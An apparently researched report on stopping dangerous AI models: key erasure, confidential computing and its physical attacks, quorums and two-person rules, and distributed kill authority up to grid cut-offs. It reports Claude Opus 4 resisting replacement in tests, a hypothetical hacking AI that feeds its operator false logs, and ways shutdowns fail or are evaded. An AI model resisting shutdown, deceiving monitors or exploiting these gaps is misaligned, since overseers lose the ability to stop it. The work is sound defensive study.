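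To stop the model, the machines must erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because the model can keep running without the key once the weights are decrypted. Software inside the protected memory can do this on command or when the time limit expires. If that software fails, cutting the power clears the chips' memory. The overseer should first refuse requests for new keys, or machines that restart automatically could load the model again within minutes.

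NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* confirms that a data centre operator who cannot read the weights can still stop the model, for example by deleting the running program.

Destroying every copy of the key, including the backups, is a form of deletion because it makes all the encrypted files unreadable, even forgotten ones and those a thief has already taken. Thieves may keep an encrypted file for years, hoping to get the key later by breaking into the key service, or to break the encryption using advances in mathematics or quantum computing. Destroying the key prevents them from stealing it later, but they could still read the file if they managed to break the encryption.

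| Act | Running copies | Thief with the encrypted file | Thief with a decrypted copy | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the next key | Continue until they restart or their time runs out | Still needs the key | Unaffected | Blocks new copies; can reverse the decision |
| Clear keys and memory | Stop | Still needs the key | Unaffected | Has stopped the model; can restart it by releasing the key |
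| Destroy every copy of the key | Continue unless someone also clears them | Can no longer get the key from the owner | Unaffected | Can never restart the model from the encrypted files |

None of the three acts affects a thief who already has decrypted weights, so unencrypted files left over from training are a risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying these files as soon as the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside protected hardware from the beginning.

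Decryption keys and chip licences complement each other. Refusing a key can halt a single model without disturbing other work on the same chips. Refusing a licence also stops a thief from running weights that have already been decrypted, if the thief is using chips that require a licence.

In theory, a model could run without being decrypted by using homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data that stays encrypted. The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes this, with a key split among custodians who could disable the model by destroying their shares. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet practical at the scale and speed AI models need.

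### What current chips can protect

Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid confidential computing when serving a model. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same work with and without protection on an eight-chip machine. With well-configured software, protection reduced serving throughput by about 1 to 3 percent, even though the machine also encrypted data passing between chips. With poorly configured software, protection reduced it by 30 to 40 percent.

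With the protection, training on all eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower. On a training run that uses $1 billion of computing, this would add at least $100 million to the cost. That gives developers a reason to train without the protection, which would leave unencrypted weights behind. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only its effect on performance. They did not time the attestation and start-up that a developer would have to repeat after a false stop.

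The protected area is also growing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 AI chips and 36 processors form a single protected unit. The unit is more than large enough to hold a two-terabyte model. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to protect a whole rack.

Someone with physical access to a server can still defeat this protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attached a device costing less than $1,000 to servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They extracted a secret key, which attestation depends on, from fully updated Intel machines. They could then pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI work without protection.

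An attacker who can do this could get a key service to release the key to an unprotected machine. This would defeat the stop as well as the encryption, because only the approved software enforces the time limit, and the attacker's machine would not have to run it. Even if the developer refused every later key request, the attacker could keep using the weights already decrypted.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that the design is meant to protect against a cloud company's software and administrators but relies on the company not to physically attack its running machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a fix requires changing the processor hardware, and that the attacker has to install a device on the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre. Guards can't stop every attack, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was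 enough to extract a root secret from one line of AMD processors.

RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks, which these processors do not provide. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors known to be in secure places. A developer could fairly easily keep a list of such processors in its own buildings. For rented machines, it would have to rely on the company renting them out and on that company's guards.

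### Enclosures that erase secrets

Some designers want to put AI chips in enclosures that detect physical attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that only leave evidence of tampering from those that react to it. The reactions range from erasing secrets to permanent self-destruction, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Some commercial key-storage devices already erase their keys when someone tampers with them. AI chips are harder to enclose because they need powerful cooling and fast connections, which both must pass through the enclosure wall.

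*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip together with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. Tampering would wipe the secrets on both, including the private key the chip uses to sign its measurements. A key service would then refuse to give the chip a decryption key, because the chip could no longer prove its identity. Designers could also have the chip burn out tiny fuses, which would disable it permanently.

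These reactions would frustrate a thief but could help a saboteur, who only has to trigger them. A contractor with a few minutes beside a rack might be able to do that, and a leaking cooling pipe might do it by accident. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers enclosures that hold anything from a single chip to a full rack or more. If one enclosure surrounded 72 chips, a single disturbance could stop all of them. An intruder could also trigger the enclosure after a theft to erase evidence from the chips' memory.

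The harm depends on what the enclosure destroys. If it erases only temporary keys and the contents of memory, the operator can inspect the machine, restore its identity and load the model again. If it burns fuses, the company has to buy new chips. If it erases the only copy of the key to the weights, the model is lost. A developer should therefore keep backups of the master key elsewhere and let the enclosure automatically destroy only what the developer can replace. Permanently disabling chips makes more sense in places the developer can't guard, where theft is more likely.

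Enclosures must also protect chips during power cuts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that if a chip's safeguards need power, a thief could tamper with the chip while the power is off. The tamper protection must keep working during an emergency power cut, but the cut must not trigger it, or every emergency stop would erase the chips' identities.

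### What should survive a stop

After a stop, someone must decide whether to keep the weights. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by US Representative Ted Lieu, would require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records). The bill does not explain this requirement, but its other clauses suggest some reasons. Officials must check that the company has obeyed the order. The company can also ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days, but winning would not restore deleted weights.

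Anthropic made a broader promise in November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise concerns the retirement of old models, not emergencies. Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
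- Some users value particular models.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative of the four.

The first reason is directly relevant to shutdown. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and took harmful actions when it had no other option. Preserving the weights could make shutdown more reliable if a model has less reason to resist a shutdown it can recover from. Anthropic offered no test of whether its promise has this effect. *Model weight preservation*, a commentary on the promise, calls it a good precedent but says its direct benefits are doubtful.

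The argument for deletion is that nobody can steal weights that no longer exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 committed the company to deleting a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately, though it expected this to be rare. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. For the sixteen weeks between its promise to preserve its models and the rewrite, both public commitments were in force, and they would have conflicted if Anthropic had been unable to secure a released model.

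Suppose nine stops in ten turn out to be false alarms or to have a cause that engineers can fix, replacing the model would cost $2 billion, and theft would do $100 billion of harm. Deleting the weights after every stop would then cost an average of $1.8 billion per stop. If the chance of theft is 1 percent a year, keeping the weights for 60 days while people investigate carries an expected harm of about $164 million. Immediate deletion is better only if the chance of theft during those 60 days exceeds 1.8 percent. The chance could be that high if intruders were already in the network and the company could not move the weights out of their reach.

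A waiting period before a key is destroyed gives the owner time to reverse a mistake. When a customer schedules a key for deletion, AWS makes it unusable at once but destroys it only after 7 to 30 days, and the customer can cancel until then. An attacker who ordered the deletion would still cause a false stop, but the owner would have at least a week to notice and cancel the deletion. AI developers may need longer than the 30-day maximum, because the AI Kill Switch Act allows 60 days for going to court.

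Preserved weights are safest as an encrypted file in one guarded place, with the key offline in another, so that a thief would have to break into both places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* estimates that AI chips last about three years. To keep a model usable for decades, the developer must therefore keep adding new hardware to the list of machines that may receive the key. Otherwise, it could eventually have both the file and the key but no approved machine to use them on.

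Investigators also need to know what the model did before the stop. They cannot learn this from the weights alone, and privacy protections may have removed other evidence. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a design in which machines delete temporary readable files at shutdown, and NVIDIA wants audit logs to exclude prompts and responses. A developer could instead encrypt a continuous record of the model's activity with a separate key, store it outside the machine and let investigators open it only after a stop. That record would also be worth stealing because it would contain customers' secrets.

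The developer could let one authorised person order a key withheld or a model cleared from memory, because it can later release the key or reload the model. It should be stricter about who can release or destroy the preserved key. Someone able to release it alone could steal the model, and someone able to destroy it alone could turn an unwarranted shutdown into a permanent loss.

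## Two-person rules and quorums

A two-person rule allows an action only if two authorised people take part. A quorum requires at least k of n authorised holders to act, for example three of five. A company can use either to prevent one employee from releasing the key to its weights. It can also apply them to a shutdown, but a second approver may be asleep when the company needs to shut the model down.

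### The rule in nuclear practice

The U.S. Air Force uses the two-person concept so that nobody acting alone can carry out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy (2009) uses it to prevent a lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a sealed copy. The copy is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same time, and a crew in another launch centre must do the same. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both quickly enough.

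A two-person rule adds delay but no protection if the second person is in the room but approves everything without looking. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task and to be in a position to notice a wrong step.

A competent second person may notice a careless colleague's mistake. Requiring two people also means that a rogue employee has to find an accomplice and that an attacker who uses threats has to coerce two people.

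Two-person rules are meant to prevent disasters like the Germanwings crash of March 2015. The co-pilot waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and deliberately crashed the plane. The lock, meant to keep hijackers out, also kept out the captain, who could have saved the flight. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, though German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017.

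The rule does not help if the two people conspire. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to rotate the duty, so that conspirators cannot count on working together. A thief who can choose the approver will always pick an accomplice. If the system picks at random from nine colleagues, the accomplice will get one request in nine on average, and the other requests will go to people who might report them.

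A forged order can also defeat the rule, because both people check it against the same evidence. If an enemy had the launch code, both officers would find that it matched. The officers also cannot check whether a genuine order is sensible. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

### Two approvers for the weights

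RAND includes approval by several people in SL3, its security level for resisting criminal groups and insiders. At least two people must approve each change to sensitive code. Each copy of the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies. If any two of those 20 could approve a copy, there would be 190 pairs who could conspire to make one, but only 19 if a particular executive had to be one of the two.

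For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights to be a custodian, the most thoroughly vetted grade of staff. They consider dual approval especially important because a private company cannot vet its employees as deeply as a government can.

Under the two-person rule that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* presents this as a practice that other security-conscious organisations already follow. In February 2026, Anthropic said the requirement also covered other sensitive resources.

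Anthropic claims only that this control makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. Its protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The second employee reviews these people's requests, so Anthropic does not promise that the review would stop one of them from stealing the weights.

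Exceptions can also undermine a two-person rule. RAND calls it critical that nobody can get around the second approval, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses in its security controls generally.

Some people with access to model weights do not work for the developer. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic uses "insiders" to mean its own employees, not staff at cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. Requiring a second approver at Anthropic does not restrain a cloud engineer who can act without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic does require partners that host its models to have their own approval controls and code review by several people.

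A chief executive may also be able to pressure both approvers. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the CEO, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A second approval provides that protection only if the approver can refuse the CEO without losing their job.

These rules are for access to weights, and they could do harm if a company applied them unchanged to a shutdown. RAND's SL3 also requires a security review before any sensitive action, which may cause a significant delay. That delay is acceptable when someone wants to copy the weights, but a stop command sent through the same approval system would have to wait too. NIST's older guidance, reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, says that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public safety needs an immediate response, while the current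 version only tells them to consider the risk. The older wording is the better default for stopping a dangerous model.

A company can let one person use the shutdown software but require two people to approve each change to it, because a saboteur could disable the software by changing it.

### Splitting a key

An approval system is software, so someone who can alter it may be able to remove the approval requirement. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, enforces a quorum mathematically. It splits a secret, such as a decryption key, into shares that are useless until enough holders combine them.

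Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The company picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line y = 42 + 5x. It gives each holder one of the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57, and erases the original number.

The people holding 47 and 57 know that the line rises by 10 over two steps, so its slope is 5. They go back one step from 47 and find 42 at x = 0. Someone who holds only the 47 cannot do this, because a line of any slope could pass through that point. To require three holders, the company would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a quorum of k needs a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1.

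Real keys are much longer, up to 78 digits for a 32-byte key. Real systems also replace each result with its remainder after division by a large prime number, so that k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

Secret sharing is vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine that combines them briefly has the whole key and an intruder on that machine could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this problem for commands and licences. Each holder's device uses its share to produce part of a signature on one particular message, and any k parts combine into a complete signature. The full signing key never exists in one place, and a thief who intercepts a complete signature has permission only for that message.

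Petrie suggests a related method, multisignature, for chip licences. Each party has its own key, and a licence needs signatures from enough of them. Threshold signatures have an advantage for chips with a public key built into the circuits, because the holders can change while the public key stays the same.

Cryptography is better suited to granting permission than to enforcing a stop. It can keep two people from assembling a key that needs three, but it cannot make a machine carry out a valid stop command. An intruder who controls the machine might make it skip the signature check, so the company still needs a circuit breaker to cut the power.

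### How many holders should it take?

If each of n holders acts with chance p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them act is:

**P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n, and each term is the chance that exactly i of them act. Suppose a company has five holders and a 0.9 chance of reaching each of them in time. The chance of reaching exactly three is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 7.3 percent. The chance is 32.8 percent for exactly four and 59.0 percent for all five. Adding these gives a 99.1 percent chance that a stop needing three of the five succeeds.

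The same formula gives the risk of a false stop if p is the chance that an attacker controls a holder, which the table sets at 0.02. All the figures are invented.

| Holders needed | Stop succeeds in time | Attacker controls enough holders to force a stop | Holders an attacker must silence to block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 0.38% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 3 |
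| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.00008% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | Practically zero | 1 |

The number of people a company can call matters as much as the quorum. If it names two people and needs both, it can reach them in time in only 81 percent of cases, which is worse than relying on one person. If it can call five people, it can reach at least two of them in 99.95 percent of cases.

Copying the weights should require a high quorum because a theft is irreversible and a legitimate copy can usually wait. If four of the five must approve, the company reaches the quorum on the first day 91.9 percent of the time and within two days 99.3 percent of the time, assuming the days are independent. Destroying the last key is also irreversible and should require a quorum at least as high.

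Restarting a stopped model should also require a high quorum, so that an intruder who controls one or two holders cannot undo a justified stop. But a higher quorum can take longer to assemble, which prolongs the outage after a false stop. Requiring approval from three of five holders is a reasonable compromise in this example.

The quorum for a shutdown should be low, because a missed stop can do much more harm than a false one and there may be no time to try again. Requiring two holders instead of one makes a forced stop 25 times less likely but raises the chance of a missed stop from 1 in 100,000 to 46 in 100,000. Many companies would accept that trade-off if they had time to call the holders.

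The company needs separate keys for stopping the model and decrypting the weights. If one key did both, the small quorum needed to stop the model could also steal the weights.

With a lapsing licence, the holders must act to keep the model running rather than to stop it. If three of five must sign a renewal every day, and each is available 90 percent of the time, too few will sign about three times a year, and each time could cause a false stop. Lowering the quorum to two would reduce this to about once in six years, but then four holders instead of three would have to refuse before the licence lapsed. It may be better to keep the quorum at three and give people longer to sign. If a weekly licence raised each holder's availability to 99 percent, too few would sign only about once in 100,000 renewals.

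### Saboteurs, absences and shared failures

The main objection to letting one person trigger a shutdown is the risk of sabotage. If any one of the five holders can do it, an attacker needs to bribe, deceive or threaten only the most vulnerable of them. In 2007, a contractor was able to cut the power at California's grid operator without anyone else's approval.

A company could limit the damage one holder could do by letting one holder stop the model at one site but requiring two to stop it everywhere. Or it could let one holder pause the model everywhere while the others check the reason. The pause should not end automatically if nobody confirms it, because a failure in the messaging system could then restart a dangerous model. Ending the pause should require the same quorum as any other restart.

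The main objection to high quorums is that too few holders may respond in time. If an emergency allows only ten minutes and each of five holders independently has a 50 percent chance of answering within that time, a one-person stop succeeds 96.9 percent of the time, a two-person stop 81.3 percent, and a three-person stop 50 percent. Requiring a second approver is reasonable when there are hours to spare, but it may make a stop too unreliable in a fast emergency.

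Holidays and unfilled posts have a similar effect. If two of the five holders are away, a quorum of three needs all three who remain. At the original chance of 0.9 each, it succeeds only 72.9 percent of the time, while a quorum of two succeeds 97.2 percent of the time.

The formula assumes the holders fail independently, but a common-cause failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose every request to the holders goes through one messaging system, which fails 2 percent of the time. No quorum can then succeed more than 98 percent of the time, however many holders it has. The success rate of a one-of-five quorum falls from 99.999 to about 98 percent, and that of a three-of-five quorum falls from 99.1 to 97.2 percent.

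A second messaging system helps if it fails independently of the first, so the two must not depend on the same network, login service or power supply. Both would then fail at once only 0.04 percent of the time, and a shutdown that needs two of five holders would succeed 99.91 percent of the time. A holder at the data centre who can see the alarms and reach a breaker does not need a message.

Attackers can also exploit systems that the holders share. If there is a 0.1 percent chance that an intruder controls the login service all five holders use, the chance that an attacker can force a three-of-five stop rises from 0.008 to about 0.11 percent. The same intruder could approve a copy of the weights if that approval depended on the same logins. Having identical laptops and the same administrator also makes two approvers less independent.

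Thiergart and colleagues cite NIST's advice to use different technologies so that a single flaw does not disable everything, and its warning that the extra complexity can lead to mistakes. Holders of a stop key could use devices from two manufacturers without much trouble. With five different devices and five procedures, someone would be more likely to forget in an emergency how theirs worked.

### Coercion and imitation

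Anthropic's 2025 list of threats includes attackers who coerce employees into helping them. One defence is a duress code, which an employee enters instead of the normal code when threatened. The system appears to accept the code but silently alerts the security team.

If a holder enters a duress code while approving a copy of the weights, the system should withhold the copy and show an ordinary delay, such as a wait for the next approver. If the holder enters it while ordering a stop, the system should probably carry out the stop and raise the alarm, because a frightened holder may have entered the wrong code in a real emergency. The company should then exclude that holder from the restart quorum until someone has checked that they are safe. NIST similarly advises organisations to disable, within a set time, the accounts of people through whom an adversary is likely to do harm.

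Attackers can also deceive holders with AI-generated voices and video. Someone who could imitate the chief executive live could call each holder in turn and give the same false order. A high quorum protects less against this attack than the table suggests, because the same imitation could fool all the holders.

Missile crews partly guard against impersonation by checking a code instead of relying on recognising a voice. An AI company can require each order to carry a digital signature made with a physical security key, or tell holders to call back on a number they already have. But a signature only proves which key someone used, so a request for the weights will still pass the check if a fake executive has persuaded an employee to sign it with a genuine key.

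Someone with an honest warning may have lost their security key or be calling from an unknown number. If holders can see the monitoring data themselves, they can judge whether there is an emergency without first verifying the caller's identity. A call that only asks them to check the data is therefore useful even if it comes from a stranger.

Attackers could use a faked voice to prevent a stop, for example by telling holders that an alarm is only a test. They would have to persuade all five holders if any one of them can stop the model, but only three if a stop requires a quorum of three. The company can make this harder with a rule that no phone call cancels a stop and that only the restart quorum can restart the model.

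### Drills and succession

The 0.9 chance of reaching a holder was invented, but a company can measure its own. It could hold 20 unannounced drills a year, at different hours, and record how many of the five holders respond in time. If 90 of the 100 calls succeed, the chance of reaching a holder is probably between about 0.83 and 0.94. A stop that needs three of the five holders would then succeed between 96 and 99.8 percent of the time. Even that range is too narrow if the same events, such as a holiday, keep several holders from answering.

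Drills should sometimes continue until a machine halts, because security software can interfere with a command that people almost never use. NIST's catalogue includes measures that disable accounts after a period of inactivity and report logins at unusual hours. A stop account could trigger both if it sits unused for a year and then sends its first command at three in the morning. NIST makes an exception for "accounts of last resort", which people use when the network is down, for example, and which stay available because they don't expire automatically. A company should give its stop accounts that status and log every use of them.

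The company also has to replace holders who leave. NIST requires organisations to have a process for changing shared passwords when someone leaves the group, and it warns that shared accounts reduce accountability. Individual stop keys avoid both problems, because the company can cancel one person's key without changing the others and can see whose key was used.

Secret shares take more work, since a departing holder may keep a copy. The company can issue new shares of the same secret by choosing a new line that still starts at 42. With a slope of 8, the new shares are 50, 58 and 66. Someone who combined the old share of 47 with the new share of 58 would calculate a slope of 11 and the wrong secret, 36. But two former holders who both kept their old shares could still recover 42. If enough holders to form a quorum have left, the company needs a new secret and must encrypt the weights again.

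Losing too many key shares can make the weights unreadable. Suppose that each of five shares has an independent 5 percent chance of being lost over ten years and that nobody replaces lost shares. If recovery needs all five, the company has a 22.6 percent chance of losing the key. If it needs any three, the chance is about 0.12 percent. The risk is more serious under RAND's SL5, which rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. A company at that level would have to replace lost shares promptly, while a quorum still existed, and avoid having three of its five holders travel on the same flight.

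Someone must also appoint and remove holders. If the chief executive does this alone, they can replace holders until enough of them will approve copying the weights or refuse to shut the model down. Requiring the other holders to agree to each change would make this harder, but all five would still work for a company that loses money whenever the model is off.

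## Spreading the power to stop over several bodies

Five stop-key holders who work for the same company can all be reachable and still refuse to stop a profitable model. One remedy is to give outside bodies some of the power. Kill authority is the recognised power to order or carry out a shutdown. Distributed kill authority means that several separate bodies hold it, such as a developer, a cloud company, a regulator and an electricity supplier. The authority can be independent, so that any one of them can stop the system alone, or joint, so that several must agree first.

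Letting each body stop the model alone guards mainly against missed stops, while requiring several to agree guards mainly against false ones, as with low and high quorums of employees. But outside bodies differ in which machines they can stop. For example, if the developer that serves its model from Ohio, Oregon and Norway refuses to act, the operators in Oregon and Norway can each halt the machines in their own buildings, but someone else, perhaps the electricity supplier, has to stop those in Ohio. The model stops completely only if all three act, even though none needs another's permission.

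### The Brown University ladder

In their October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an AI system as a ladder, with cutting grid power at the top because it is the most costly and least precise. The holders and reasons for failure in the table come from their paper, but the speeds and the last column are rough estimates.

| Rung | Who holds it | Speed and precision | Why it may fail | Access to weights |
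|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer; the firm using the model | Seconds if automatic; stops nothing by itself | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely | None from reading answers; possible if the monitor runs beside the model |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection or credential revocation | Developer, cloud company | Minutes; can single out one account | The AI has credentials nobody knows about | Likely if the same administrator can also grant access |
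| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Minutes; one model | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | Likely unless the stop command has its own account |
| 4. Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | Minutes with staff on site; a rack, a hall or a building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | None from an outside breaker; possible for staff at the racks |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlord | Hours or more; isolates a site but leaves it running | One missed connection is enough | None if the traffic is encrypted |
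| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Seconds to switch, far longer to get an order; a whole site | Backup power, or machines outside US jurisdiction | None |

Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which a developer can't shut down an AI built on its model. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the adapted model or its hardware. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

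The data centre operator is the nearest body that could halt this system quickly, but it neither built the model nor monitors it. Such cases could be hard to trace, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it.

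Developers are trying to speed up the lower levels of the shutdown process. According to Axios, OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI guard watching other models. That could allow a shutdown within seconds of detecting a problem, but only on machines that OpenAI controls.

### Stopping power and access to weights

A utility can cut a site's electricity without access to the model weights. An internet carrier can disconnect the site, and if the developer encrypts its traffic, the carrier learns only the traffic's volume and destination. Both can therefore hold the power to stop a model without adding to the risk of theft, except that they learn where the machines are.

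A cloud administrator who manages a customer's machines may be able to copy their disks, record the contents of their memory or create a new account with access to both. Confidential computing blocks some of these methods, though current chips do not withstand physical attack. The developer can also limit the administrator's permissions. Cloud platforms let a customer authorise someone to switch off a machine without letting them read its storage, and an account can be allowed to revoke credentials but not issue them.

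Outside monitoring can make a model easier to copy. A regulator that received every answer a model gave would soon have enough material for distillation, even without access to the weights. To reduce this risk, an outside monitor could receive alerts and short samples instead of the full record.

In general, the more precisely a body can stop models, the closer its access must be to the weights. To halt one model without stopping the others on the same machines, it needs access to the software that manages models, which usually loads the weights too. A stop command with its own account, able only to halt a named model, would largely remove this tradeoff. A developer could then give a regulator the power to stop a single model, rather than only the power to cut electricity to the machines.

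### Data centres that kept running without the grid

Giving the utility the power to stop a model carries the least risk of theft, but two recent events in Virginia cast doubt on how effectively it could use that power.

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line. The line's automatic attempts to reconnect produced six faults in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup supplies, and about 1,260 megawatts of that load stayed off the grid for hours.

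No utility equipment had disconnected the data centres. Many data centres count voltage disturbances. They typically switch to backup power after three within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. Either batteries take over instantly and supply power until a generator starts, or a spinning flywheel supplies it while a diesel engine starts.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 am. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect, and PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, or almost 4 percent of its load at the time. It was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history. According to Savalia (2026), *3 GW Off PJM, Again*,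 the main drop took only seconds.

Nobody was trying to stop a model in either event, and the data centres disconnected from the grid automatically. But their equipment reacts to any loss of voltage, so it would probably respond the same way to an ordered power cut. If a site stored enough fuel for two days, the model would keep running for two days after the utility cut the power, unless someone also shut off the generators or the computers.

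Cutting off many data centres at once would also disturb the grid. When a large load vanishes, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or set off further disconnections. After one such loss, the grid operator PJM reduced generation and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes. An official who wanted to disconnect a whole region's data centres would need to warn the grid operator first, and might have to disconnect them in stages.

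Existing emergency powers over data centres are meant to keep the power on for other customers, not to stop a model. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an order that lets an electricity distributor direct large customers to use backup power if needed. Using it to stop a model would be counterproductive, because it would move the data centre onto backup power, which the utility can't cut.

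On-site power supply is growing too. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of 59 data centres planned with on-site electricity generation. Their generating capacity would total about 90 gigawatts, more than twenty times the load that left PJM's grid in July 2026, although local opposition and worries about reliability may prevent some of the projects. Where a site burns piped gas, the gas supplier would gain some of the electricity company's lost power to shut it down, but no outside company could switch off a site running on its own fuel tanks in this way.

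Cutting the power therefore requires the cooperation of someone on the site, or of officers who can enter it. Colgan and colleagues call the grid a weak backstop at best. They think that if private firms refuse to act, the realistic option in the United States is to go through the courts.

### Matching the stop to the incident

A narrow action high on the ladder may do less damage than a broad one lower down, so officials should not simply start at the bottom and climb until something works. Disconnecting a single rented rack, for example, would disturb fewer people than ending all customers' access to a popular model. In a November 2026 analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the same kind of intervention can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data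 centre operator can switch off one chip or the entire building.

The choice also depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues say that a developer could stop a malicious customer by restricting access to the model or blocking the software the customer uses to run it. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination among the bodies that control those measures.

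They suggest four questions to answer before anyone orders a stop. In the case of the mid-sized firm, the answers might be as follows:

- **Where is the incident coming from?** Investigators trace the attacks to racks that the firm rents in a shared data centre.
- **What is the least disruptive way to halt it?** The operator can cut the power to those racks, including their batteries, and leave other tenants running.
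- **Who controls that measure, and how can they be contacted?** The site's duty manager does, if the authorities have a number that someone answers at night.
- **How will anyone check that it worked?** The racks stop drawing power, and the hospitals and utilities watch for further attacks.

The last check is the most informative. If the racks are shut down but the attacks continue, either another copy is running or programs the AI started elsewhere are still active. The authorities then have grounds for a broader measure.

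Most of this preparation can happen before an emergency. In a RAND paper on fighting an AI that has spread across the world, Vermeer concludes that unilateral action at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that governments need to coordinate beforehand. Shutting down even a single data centre takes coordination. A utility that has never spoken to the data centre's operator may cut the grid supply while the operator's staff are still trying to halt the model cleanly, and the backup generators will then restore power.

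### What another holder adds

Giving another body the power to stop a model helps most when its reasons for refusing differ from those of the others. Suppose a developer would refuse to stop its model in one in five emergencies because of the cost, and a regulator would refuse equally often for unrelated reasons. Both would refuse in one in 25 emergencies. But if both refuse because the same hospitals rely on the model, adding the regulator helps much less.

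The bodies that are most independent of the developer tend to know least about the model. A utility loses relatively little when one customer is shut down, so it has less reason to keep the model running, but it can't tell whether the model is dangerous or just busy and would have to trust someone else's warning. Colgan and colleagues list disagreement over whether an AI is out of control as one of four reasons why the lower rungs might fail. Joint authority makes this problem worse, since every body that must consent has to be convinced. With independent authority, one convinced holder can act within its reach.

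Each new body with the power to stop a model also gives an attacker more people to bribe, hack or deceive. An extortionist might bribe a network engineer, and a hostile state might break into a utility's control room. Some of these bodies may also have their own motives for stopping a model. Several large cloud companies host models that compete with their own and could gain customers from a rival's outage.

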